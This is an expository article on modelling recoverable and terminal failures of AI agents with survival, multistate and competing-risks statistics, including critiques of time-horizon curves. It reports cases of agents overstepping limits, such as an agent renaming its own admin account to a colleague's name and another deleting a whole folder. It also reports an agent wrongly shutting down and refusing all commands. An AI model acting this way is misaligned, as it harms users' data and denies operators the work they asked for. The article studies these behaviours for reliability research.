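# Recoverable and terminal failures of AI agents: multistate, recurrent-event and competing-risks models

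## What makes an AI agent's failure recoverable or terminal?

An AI agent consists of a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the software that runs the model. That software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and at some point stops the model. A run is one execution of the agent from start to end, and it consists of steps. Studies define a step differently. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts each call to the language model as one step.

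An AI agent's run can last hundreds or thousands of steps, long enough for the agent to make a mistake, drift, correct the mistake and make another. Most reliability figures record only whether the run passed or when it first went wrong. Three families of statistical models keep more of the run's history. Multistate models describe how a run moves between states such as "sound" and "in error", recurrent-event models count repeated errors, and competing-risks models distinguish the different ways a run can end. Anyone who uses these models must first decide which failures a run can recover from, which is less obvious than it may seem.

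### The renamed account

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that tests agents on tasks in an imaginary software firm. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a terminal. The firm has internal websites and a chat service where language models play the agent's colleagues. In one task, the agent must ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then clone (copy) it and start a server.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the released log of one attempt at this task. The agent ran on Amazon Nova Pro, a 2024 model that is weak by current standards, but the log is unusually clear. The agent had an administrator's account on the chat service. Instead of searching the directory for Alex Turner, it opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". (Xu and colleagues describe this as renaming another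 user, but the log shows that the account was the agent's own.) The directory then listed two people named Alex Turner.

The agent then guessed a repository address and a wiki address and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". The harness then prompted it to continue 81 times, and each time it answered that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned and the account still under the wrong name.

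### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. Many errors never produce a failure, because the system never uses the incorrect state, overwrites it in time, or has enough redundancy to work around it.

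In this vocabulary, a failure is not final, because the outage that follows it ends with a "service restoration". Writers on AI agents often use "failure" differently, for the verdict on a whole run. Standards also differ in how they define related terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault, which reverses the order in the 2004 scheme.

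For agents, narrower definitions help. An error is a deviation in the agent's beliefs, plan or work that can still be repaired. Recovery is the return from an error to sound work. A failure is terminal if the run cannot return to sound work after it. An error episode is the part of a run from an error until recovery or terminal failure, whichever comes first.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure in the renamed-account run to the agent's decision to alter the directory rather than search it. That decision is the fault, although someone else could reasonably blame whoever gave administrator's rights to an agent that only needed to look up a name. The errors are the false name on the account and, later, the agent's belief that it had asked Alex Turner. The failure is the missing server. Whether it was terminal, and from which step, depends on what "cannot return" means.

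### Four ways for a failure to become final

An agent's failure can become terminal when its effects on the outside world can't be undone, for example when money has left an account for good or the agent has deleted data that nobody backed up. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state in two for this reason. The agent's context, the text it has accumulated and works from, is only data, so the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. Changes to the world are reversible only in part. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction began with archiving a single file and escalated to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out, destroying the archive it had just made. Cutting back the context would restore the agent's earlier view of the task but not the files.

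*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for reversing an action by exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party responsible for the action must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A disclosure cannot meet the last requirement, because readers still know what a message said after it is deleted. A refund is not exact restoration either, because it compensates for a payment and may not cover the whole loss. Even a successful restoration can do harm, as when an agent restores an old copy of a file and erases a colleague's later edits.

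By this test, the renamed account looks reversible, because the agent had the rights and needed only the old name. But applying the test requires judgement. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools that agents can call, and 67 of the ratings were more severe than those in the pair's own draft registry, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

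When an agent's error becomes impossible to correct, it may do so immediately. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) followed 30 recorded runs from a test of function calls state by state, looking for the exact action at which correction became impossible. They could establish such a point for nine errors, and each time it was the erroneous action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. In the nine cases, the error and the terminal failure were one event, so there was no meaningful error episode. Correction was impossible in the sense that no operation available in the simulated environment could produce the correct state. In a real company, a database administrator might have managed it.

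Rules can also make a failure terminal. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent manages a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day, according to The Decoder's *AI swings from business smarts to paranoia*. If the designers of such a simulation declare the agent bankrupt when it can no longer pay, bad purchases can end a run that would have continued had the agent been allowed to borrow. Likewise, an evaluator who stops every run at the first serious error makes that error terminal. One of the success criteria in Wang and colleagues has this effect on the renamed account. "Policy-compliant completion" requires that every action was authorised, and the task did not authorise changes to the user directory, so the run could not meet that criterion after the rename.

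A rule that stops an agent may also have nothing to do with the task. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of those 26, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Budgets are a third cause. Errors use up a run's limited steps, time or money, so the run can end even when the environment would have allowed more attempts. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Xu and colleagues describe a system that delegates web browsing to a specialised sub-agent, which often cannot finish within its step limit. The main agent then revises the plan and delegates again, but the sub-agent often fails to pick up where it left off.

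The last cause is the agent's own behaviour, when it stays in a loop that it could leave. The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench. One agent, running on an early Claude model, wrongly concluded that it had to shut down its operations, tried to contact a non-existent FBI office and refused all further commands with the words "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter." Andon Labs' researchers wrote that agents "rarely recover" from such loops, which implies that some do.

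Of the four, only the first is strictly irreversible. The others depend on something that a designer or operator could change, and a fair way to tell them apart is to ask whether more steps, a laxer rule, or a different model continuing from the same point would have saved the run. The renamed-account run ended when its budget ran out, so a log that records only the stopping reason would list it under "budget". But the agent had already given the same answer 81 times, and another 81 would probably not have helped. Its behaviour had made the failure final in practice long before the budget ran out, although a different model could have gone back to the directory, where the real Alex Turner was still listed.

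### Three meanings of recovery

"Return to sound work" is ambiguous as well, and researchers use "recovery" in at least three senses.

Under the narrowest definition of recovery, an agent recovers if its next step after a mistake is correct. This definition suits studies that label runs step by step, but such labels do not always extend past the first mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators read runs of 20 to 200 steps and recorded the position of the first mistake, which by itself cannot show whether the agent recovered.

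Recovery can also mean repairing the damaged state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) give an agent an image of a goal state and instruct it to return the computer to that state from the one where an error occurred. Dokme and colleagues use a similar definition of "state repair", which requires that the error be gone and everything that needed protection be intact at the end of the run, whether or not the task succeeded.

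In the broadest sense, an agent has recovered from an error if the run still succeeds. This is the only sense of recovery that ordinary pass-or-fail benchmarks can support.

The renamed account shows how far these can diverge. The first row below is what happened, and the other rows are invented continuations.

| After the rename, the agent ... | Next step correct? | Damaged state repaired? | Run succeeds? |
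|---|---|---|---|
| guesses addresses, writes to Mike Chen and waits | doubtful | no | no |
| writes to the real Alex Turner, clones the repository and starts the server | yes | no | yes |
| changes its account name back, then writes to Mike Chen and waits | yes | yes | no |
| looks up Alex Turner in the directory, then writes to Mike Chen anyway | yes | no | no |

An evaluator that checks only for a repository and a running server would give the second row full marks, even though the company's directory still contains a false entry. In the third row, the account is correct again, but the agent still believes that it has asked Alex Turner, so whether the state is "repaired" depends on whether the state includes the agent's beliefs.

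In measured runs, too, correcting the error and completing the task did not always coincide. Dokme and colleagues restarted agents from saved points just after an error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 of these continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of the 84 left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. In simulated customer service, agents running on Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors after receiving repair guidance, but met the user's goal in none of those cases. In the function-calling tests, 84 guided runs corrected the error at some point, and 13 of them later undid the correction.

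An agent can also change its next step without correcting the underlying error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model as the annotator. In 34 of them, some response followed the error, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response removed the whole deviation. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the loop returned in another form. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents recover. It does show that a step-by-step count could record a recovery even though the underlying error remained.

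### Hazard, survival and censoring

All three families of models use a few basic ideas from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. The hazard is the chance that the event happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. The survival curve shows the share of runs in which the event has not happened by each point in time. A run is censored if observation ends before the event happens.

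Suppose 100 runs attempt a three-step task, and the event being studied is terminal failure. Twenty runs fail at the first step. A server shutdown for maintenance then cuts off 40 of the remaining 80 at random. Those 40 runs are censored, meaning we know they survived the first step but not how they would have ended.

| Step | Runs under observation | Terminal failures | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
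| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each hazard is the number of failures divided by the number of runs still under observation. Survival is a running product: a run survives three steps with probability 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30. In general, with hazard *h* at each step,

S(N) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N).

Treating the 40 censored runs as survivors overestimates survival at 55%, and dropping them underestimates it at 25%. The product uses each run for as long as it was observed.

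The formula doesn't specify which event to use, and the choice changes what the curve means. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, survival falls below one half at step 69. If the event is terminal failure, half the runs are lost by then. If it is the first error, the agent may already have corrected the error in some of those runs.

The curve also assumes that the event happens only once and is permanent. In a multistate model, such an event moves the run into an absorbing state, which it can never leave. That may be a reasonable way to model the deletion of data that has no backup. It is usually wrong for a first error, and a multistate model can instead treat "in error" as a state the run can leave. The analyst chooses which states are absorbing, so a model can treat a failure as final even when the agent could still have recovered.

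Wang and colleagues advise treating a stopped run as censored only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to its risk of failure, as with a budget cutoff. Successful completion differs from censoring because a finished run can no longer fail. If an operator shuts down runs because they look stuck, the runs most likely to fail are removed, and the hazard estimated from the remaining runs is too low.

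The failure in the run with the renamed account can be classed as recoverable or terminal, depending on the purpose of the analysis. The agent was stuck at the cutoff, but recovery was still possible, so someone studying how long such loops last would censor the run at the last waiting turn. For someone who needed the server running within the budget, reaching the cutoff was the terminal failure.

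## What do success curves that stop at the first failure say about recovery?

The best-known evidence on how AI agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then has agents attempt the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes in half its attempts.

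This curve counts each run only as a pass or a fail, so it doesn't directly record errors or recoveries. Analysts have still drawn conclusions about recovery from its shape.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits METR's first set of 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. In this model an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

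S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

The agent then has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

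One possible cause of a constant hazard is a chain of subtasks in which any failure ends the attempt. Ord took the good fit of the constant-hazard model as indirect evidence of such a chain, and inferred that current agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". If agents routinely repaired failed subtasks, they could fail at a subtask and still complete the whole task.

Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. The difference could also arise because METR's human curve pools people of different ability, and the more able ones account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

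### From a constant to a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter to the constant-hazard model. The new parameter, the shape *k*, determines how the hazard changes with time:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k), with a hazard proportional to t^(k−1).

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises over time when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. It falls when *k* is below 1, so a long-running run is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. The table gives success rates for four values of *k*, all with a 50% horizon of one hour.

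| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 1% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton's estimate of *k* was about 0.37 for humans and significantly below 1 for every AI model. The result for AI models persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because adding a parameter never makes the fit worse.

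Ord describes the models' values as clustered around 0.6, whereas Hamilton puts state-of-the-art models between 0.6 and 0.9. As the table shows, the difference is large for long tasks. The data are also weak at the extremes. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's.

Ord's post does not return to recovery, although the premise of the earlier inference no longer held. A falling hazard could mean, more optimistically, that an agent well into a task has understood it and corrects its later mistakes. On that reading, the lower value of *k* for humans would mean that people recover better than agents.

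### A success rate that fell faster than predicted

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a different benchmark. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, three times per task and with two kinds of harness, totaling 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by estimated human time into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long.

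Khanal and colleagues use as their baseline the same chain of independent steps that Ord considered. With the simpler harness, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. They treated a long task as about four times as long as a short one, so the baseline predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on long tasks. The observed rate was 22.2%. They attribute such gaps to errors that depend on one another. After a wrong tool call or a wrong hypothesis, they argue, an agent tends to persist in the error instead of recovering.

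The baseline already assumes no recovery, which is a problem for this explanation. It multiplies the success rates of the parts, so one failed part fails the whole run. An agent that never recovers from its first error does as badly as the formula predicts, but no worse. Failure to recover could push the result below the prediction only if the agent recovered fairly often in short tasks, which would raise the starting figure of 75.8%, and less often in long ones. Alternatively, long tasks may contain harder parts.

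Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the fourth-power rule predicts from the success rates that Khanal and colleagues published, so the shortfall is not general either. Mistral's 24B model completed 62.6%, against a prediction of 29.5%. The predictions also depend on the assumption that long tasks take four times as long as short ones. By the study's own categories, every long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one, and a factor of six lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, below what the model achieved. The average success rate did not fall further from long to very long tasks.

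As a second piece of evidence, Khanal and colleagues report that the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first subtask rose with task length, from 1% to 25% for GLM-4.5 Air. But they divided every task into three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a longer task probably involved more work. Their harness also aborted any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, so we can't tell whether the agent would have left the loop.

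### Human time is not time within a run

The horizontal axis shows how long people need for the whole task, but all these arguments rely on reading it as time elapsed during the attempt. Points at one hour and four hours come from different tasks, and METR's method does not use how long the agent takes, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

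The curve can be read as a history of runs only if the first hour of a four-hour task is like a one-hour task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and notes that it can't be tested with METR's data, because no task appears in them at two lengths.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 current tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 human minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Success rates therefore fall little in that range, so a hazard per minute calculated from them will be low there, even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change as their runs proceed. Khanal and colleagues found a similar mismatch in document processing, where tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need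 only four to eight tool calls.

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* shows that a model with no sequence of events can reproduce the curve. Hilton supposes that a task is as hard as its hardest subtask, and that a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one. Each task is assigned a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, and each agent a number of random scores in proportion to its ability. The agent succeeds if its best score exceeds the highest difficulty. With *m* scores and *n* difficulties, the chance of success is m / (m + n), which yields METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes for the AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Agents in this model never make errors that they could recover from. Ord replied that the constant hazard was only a first approximation, and that it could be combined with Hilton's idea.

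### Easy and hard tasks together

Even if the prefix assumption held, a falling hazard could come from the mix of tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 10% per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 50%. The agent then completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks, 43% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. These averages give a hazard of 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth. The hazard appears to fall, although it is constant in every task, because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones among the tasks still running.

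Ord had described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao extends the point by showing that a suitable mix of constant hazards exactly reproduces any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, and METR's log-logistic curve when its slope is 1 or less. In Zhao's more general model, each task has its own difficulty, unrelated to its length. A fitted shape of 0.6 in that model shows only that the true shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.532, lower than the values that had changed Ord's mind.

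Repeated runs of the same task help because they share its difficulty. If the hazard is constant, an agent that must pass a task twice faces the same total risk as one that must pass a single task twice as long, so the curve for "both runs succeed" is the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. The gap is wider if the hazard falls during a task, because the second half of a long task is then safer than a fresh start, and narrower if the hazard rises. For a Weibull model with shape parameter *k*, the gap is 1/*k* doublings.

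Zhao measured this gap in METR's records of individual runs. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling, so there is no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older release, the intervals lay entirely below one, which points to a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate, for example, was 0.30 doublings, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. This second result is less secure, because it disappears in the newer release when only the tasks that METR timed on people are kept, and it could also arise if difficulty for agents grows faster than human time does. Zhao's calculation also assumes that repeated runs of a given task fail independently of each other and that difficulty is unrelated to length.

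### One hazard, two unknowns

Suppose now that someone settled all of this and knew the true hazard of terminal failure at every hour of a run. They still would not know how well the agent recovers. An agent fails for good when it makes an error and does not recover from it, so

hazard of terminal failure = chance of an error × share of errors without recovery.

The success curve can give at most the left-hand side. As an example, two hypothetical agents work in runs of up to 100 hours. For simplicity, each error leads immediately to either recovery or terminal failure.

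| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per hour | 3% | 0.5% |
| Errors from which the agent recovers | 5 in 6 | none |
| Chance of terminal failure per hour | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Runs without terminal failure after 100 hours | 61% | 61% |
| Runs without any error after 100 hours | 5% | 61% |
| Average number of errors per run | 2.4 | 0.4 |

If recovery takes time, the two agents' failure rates match only approximately, because an agent recovering from one error is not making new progress during which it could commit another. The difference would still be far too small for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks to detect.

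Agent A is a counterexample to Ord's first inference. Its hazard is constant and its success rate squares when the task doubles in length, although it recovers from most of its errors. A falling hazard could mean that the agent makes fewer errors as the run goes on, or that it recovers from more of them. If success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, either more frequent errors or poorer recovery could explain it. The hazard gives only a minimum for the error rate, since an agent must err at least as often as it fails permanently.

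Recording the first error instead of the final result separates the two agents, but it makes A look far worse than B even though both are equally likely to survive 100 hours. The gap between the first-error and final-result curves reflects recovery, and an evaluator can measure it only by continuing to observe runs after the first error.

Agent A would benefit most from making fewer errors, and the many it repairs take time and may leave side effects. Agent B rarely errs, so a person checking its work will seldom find an error, but each one makes the task fail unless that person catches it.

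### Survival studies that stop at one event

Some researchers have applied survival analysis to the steps of actual runs, which removes the problem with human time, but they still follow each run only until a single event occurs.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a reward twice as large. Agents claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs with eight models. The risk was highest at the first step, when agents claimed in about 6% of runs. Some models had a nearly flat hazard afterwards, some failed mostly at the start, and some had a second peak late in the run.

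An agent in this experiment cannot recover, because the first claim ends the run. That design suits a study of how long agents keep to a commitment, but the resulting hazards contain no information about what an agent would do after a lapse. Pooling agents that were assigned different personas may also account for part of the early peak. The odds of claiming at a given step were more than eight times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult. In a pooled curve, the most impatient agents leave first, so the average risk among the remaining agents falls.

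Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied chat models rather than agents. In each conversation, a model first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages meant to talk it out of the answer. They recorded the turn at which the model first gave an inconsistent answer. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns. An abrupt change from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard of inconsistency, while a larger total change since the start was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues interpret the lower hazard as a sign that models adapt. Selection could also explain it, because only conversations that have already lasted several turns without an inconsistent answer can accumulate much change.

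Li and colleagues end their analysis of each conversation at the first wrong answer. A chat model that switches to a wrong answer at the third message can return to the right one at the fourth, but it gets the same survival time as a model that fails at the third message and never recovers.

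## How does a multistate model describe erring, recovering and failing for good?

A multistate model keeps following a run after the first error. It treats recovery as a move between states with its own probability, so an analyst can ask how much changing that probability would matter. The smallest version that suits an AI agent has three states: sound, in error and failed for good.

### Three states and three probabilities

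Wang and colleagues set out such a model in an appendix to their study of failed runs. At each step, a sound run errs with probability *q*. A run in error recovers with probability *r*, fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays in error.

| State before the step | Sound after it | In error after it | Failed for good after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| In error | r | 1 − r − b | b |
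| Failed for good | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to 1, because every run must be in some state after the step. The zero in the top row means that a sound run cannot fail for good without first spending at least one step in error. The bottom row makes terminal failure an absorbing state.

If *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.25, a run that starts sound is still sound after one step with probability 0.97 and in error with probability 0.03. After two steps it is sound with probability 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.948, because it either stayed sound twice or erred and then recovered. It is in error with probability 0.050 and has failed for good with probability 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. Repeating the calculation, by multiplying the matrix by itself, gives the probabilities for any later step.

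Wang and colleagues chose these values to illustrate how the model behaves and did not estimate them from any agent's runs. With *q* and *b* fixed, the results change with *r* as follows.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to the first error | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Mean steps to terminal failure | 53 | 87 | 120 | 220 |
| Mean number of error episodes before terminal failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
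| Runs that have not failed for good at step 100 | 11% | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Runs that are sound at step 100 | 5% | 23% | 36% | 58% |

The agent most likely to recover lasts about four times as long as the one that never recovers, but an estimate based on the time of the first error would rate all four agents equally.

The means follow from a short argument. A sound run errs with probability *q* at each step, so it stays sound for 1/*q* steps on average, or 33. An error episode ends at each step with probability *r* + *b*, so it lasts 1/(*r* + *b*) steps on average, and a share *b*/(*r* + *b*) of episodes end in terminal failure. If one episode in six is fatal, a run goes through six on average before it fails. In general, the mean number of episodes is

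(r + b)/b = 1 + r/b.

Each episode follows a sound stretch, so the mean time to terminal failure is the number of episodes times the average length of a sound stretch and an episode together:

(1 + r/b) × (1/q + 1/(r + b)) = (q + r + b)/(qb).

For *r* = 0.25, that is 0.33/0.0015 = 220 steps. The six episodes are spread over the whole time until failure, and an average of 2.2 of them occur in the first 100 steps.

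Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on *r*, but that reflects the range they chose, because they raised *r* from 0 to 0.25 and kept *q* and *b* fixed. Better recovery matters most for an agent that hardly recovers at all. For an agent that already has *r* = 0.25, doubling *r* raises the mean time to terminal failure from 220 to 387 steps, while halving *q* raises it to 420 and halving *b* raises it to 407.

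### What the three states leave out

Time spent in error changes the apparent shape of the hazard. The hazard of terminal failure starts at zero, since a run must err first, and then rises to about 0.5% per step. But an evaluator who passes only runs that are sound at the end would see a falling hazard, because the share of sound runs falls by 3% in the first step, by 2% in the second and eventually by about 0.5% per step. Recovery alone can therefore produce a falling hazard like the one Hamilton found in METR's data, even if the agent's three probabilities stay the same throughout the run.

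The model counts a run stuck in a loop as surviving. Wang and colleagues represent such loops as an error state that the run rarely leaves, so both *r* and *b* are small. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner would count as surviving until the budget ran out. The share of sound runs is therefore often more informative than the share that have not failed.

A further limitation is the zero in the top row. Dokme and colleagues found errors that were impossible to correct from the moment they happened, and a realistic model needs a direct move from sound to failed for good. Call its probability *a*. The mean time to terminal failure becomes

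(q + r + b)/(qb + a(r + b)).

With *a* = 0.005, one error in seven is final at once, and the mean for *r* = 0.25 falls from 220 steps to 110. Better recovery can't make up for this, because it has no effect on errors that are immediately final. The mean stays below 1/*a*, or 200 steps, however high *r* is.

The value of *b* depends on what an analyst counts as terminal failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" only in an empirical sense, for errors that nobody saw the agent recover from. An analyst who puts every run with such an error in the absorbing state will overestimate *b* if some of those runs ended before the agent would have recovered.

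### Success as a second absorbing state

In the model so far, every run eventually fails, because nothing else can end it. Most real runs have a task to finish, so the model needs a second absorbing state for success. Suppose a sound run completes its task with probability *g* at each step. It then stays sound with probability 1 − *q* − *g*.

With two absorbing states, the main question is which one the run reaches. A standard tool answers it. Remove the rows and columns of the absorbing states from the matrix, and call the remaining block **Q** (a matrix, unlike the probability *q*):

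| | Sound | In error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 − q − g | q |
| In error | r | 1 − r − b |

The *k*-th power of **Q** gives the probability that the run is in each of these states after *k* steps. Adding up the powers for all *k*, starting with the identity matrix **I** for step zero, gives the expected number of steps that the run spends in each state before it ends. The sum has a closed form, the fundamental matrix:

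I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹.

For a run that starts sound, the expected number of sound steps is (*r* + *b*)/*D* and the expected number of steps in error is *q*/*D*, where *D* = *qb* + *g*(*r* + *b*). Multiplying the sound steps by *g* gives the probability of success, which simplifies to

g / (g + q × b/(r + b)).

The second term in the denominator is the error rate times the share of errors that are fatal. A run ends with success or a fatal error, whichever comes first, and recovery helps by making fewer errors fatal.

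With *g* = 0.02 and the values used above, the results are as follows.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sound steps | 20 | 40 |
| Expected steps in error | 12 | 4 |
| Expected number of errors | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 40% | 80% |

The agent that recovers succeeds twice as often but also makes twice as many errors per run, because it continues after errors that would have ended the other agent's run. Ranking the two agents by fewest errors per run would put the less successful agent first.

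If *g* is zero, the expected total time in error is 1/*b*, or 20 steps, whatever the value of *r*, because each step in error carries the same risk of terminal failure. An agent with poor recovery spends these steps in one long episode, while an agent with good recovery spends them in many short ones with sound work in between.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a chain with the same two endings, but it groups the steps of recorded runs into states automatically and lets any state lead directly to success or failure. It measures reliability as the probability of reaching success within a given number of steps. Whether a model should allow a direct move from "in error" to success depends on the evaluator. In Dokme and colleagues' tests, some runs passed with the original error still in place, so a model of those scores would need that move.

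A constant *g* describes progress crudely, because it makes the task as likely to end at the second step as at the hundredth. For a task with ten subtasks, an analyst could use a sound state and an error state for each subtask, and the fundamental matrix would still give the expected time in each state.

### Unequal steps and changing probabilities

One step of an agent may take a second and the next, such as running a test suite, ten minutes. If time matters more than the number of steps, a continuous-time model is a better choice. It replaces the probability of a move per step with a transition intensity, the rate at which runs in one state move to another. For a short interval d*t*,

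α(t) dt = probability of moving from state *l* to state *m* between *t* and *t* + d*t*, given that the run is in *l* just before *t*.

Each possible move has its own intensity. With constant intensities *q*, *r* and *b* per minute, the formula for the mean time to terminal failure is the same, but it gives the result in minutes.

Medical statisticians have long used a model of this shape, called the illness–death model with recovery. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a trial with 1,022 heart-failure patients, who could be at home, in hospital or dead. The patients returned to hospital 3,016 times, and 663 of them died. An analysis that stopped at each patient's first readmission would have missed most of those events. The model also includes death at home, which corresponds to an agent's direct move from sound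 to failed.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates the probability of each state at each time without assuming that the intensities are constant or follow any other particular shape. At each time when a run changes state, the analyst divides the number of runs that make each move by the number that were in that move's starting state just before. These fractions go into a matrix, with the probabilities of staying in the same state on the diagonal. Multiplying the matrices in time order gives the estimate. With only two states, sound and failed, this reduces to the running product used for the survival curve.

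Suppose 100 runs start out sound. After the second step, a server shutdown cuts off a random half of the sound runs and a random half of those in error.

| Step | Sound before | New errors | In error before | Recoveries | Terminal failures | Estimated sound | Estimated in error | Estimated failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
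| 3 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |

At step 3, a quarter of the runs in error fail for good. An estimated 16% of runs were in error, so the share that have failed for good rises by 4 percentage points to 8%.

The estimate describes only the period that the runs cover. To predict what happens at step 500 from runs of 100 steps, an analyst has to assume how the probabilities continue after step 100, and usually also that the run's history does not matter.

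### Does the run's history matter?

That last assumption is the Markov assumption. It holds if the chance of the next move depends only on the current state and, where the probabilities change over time, on the time since the start. It must not depend on how the run reached that state, how many errors came earlier or how long the run has been in the state.

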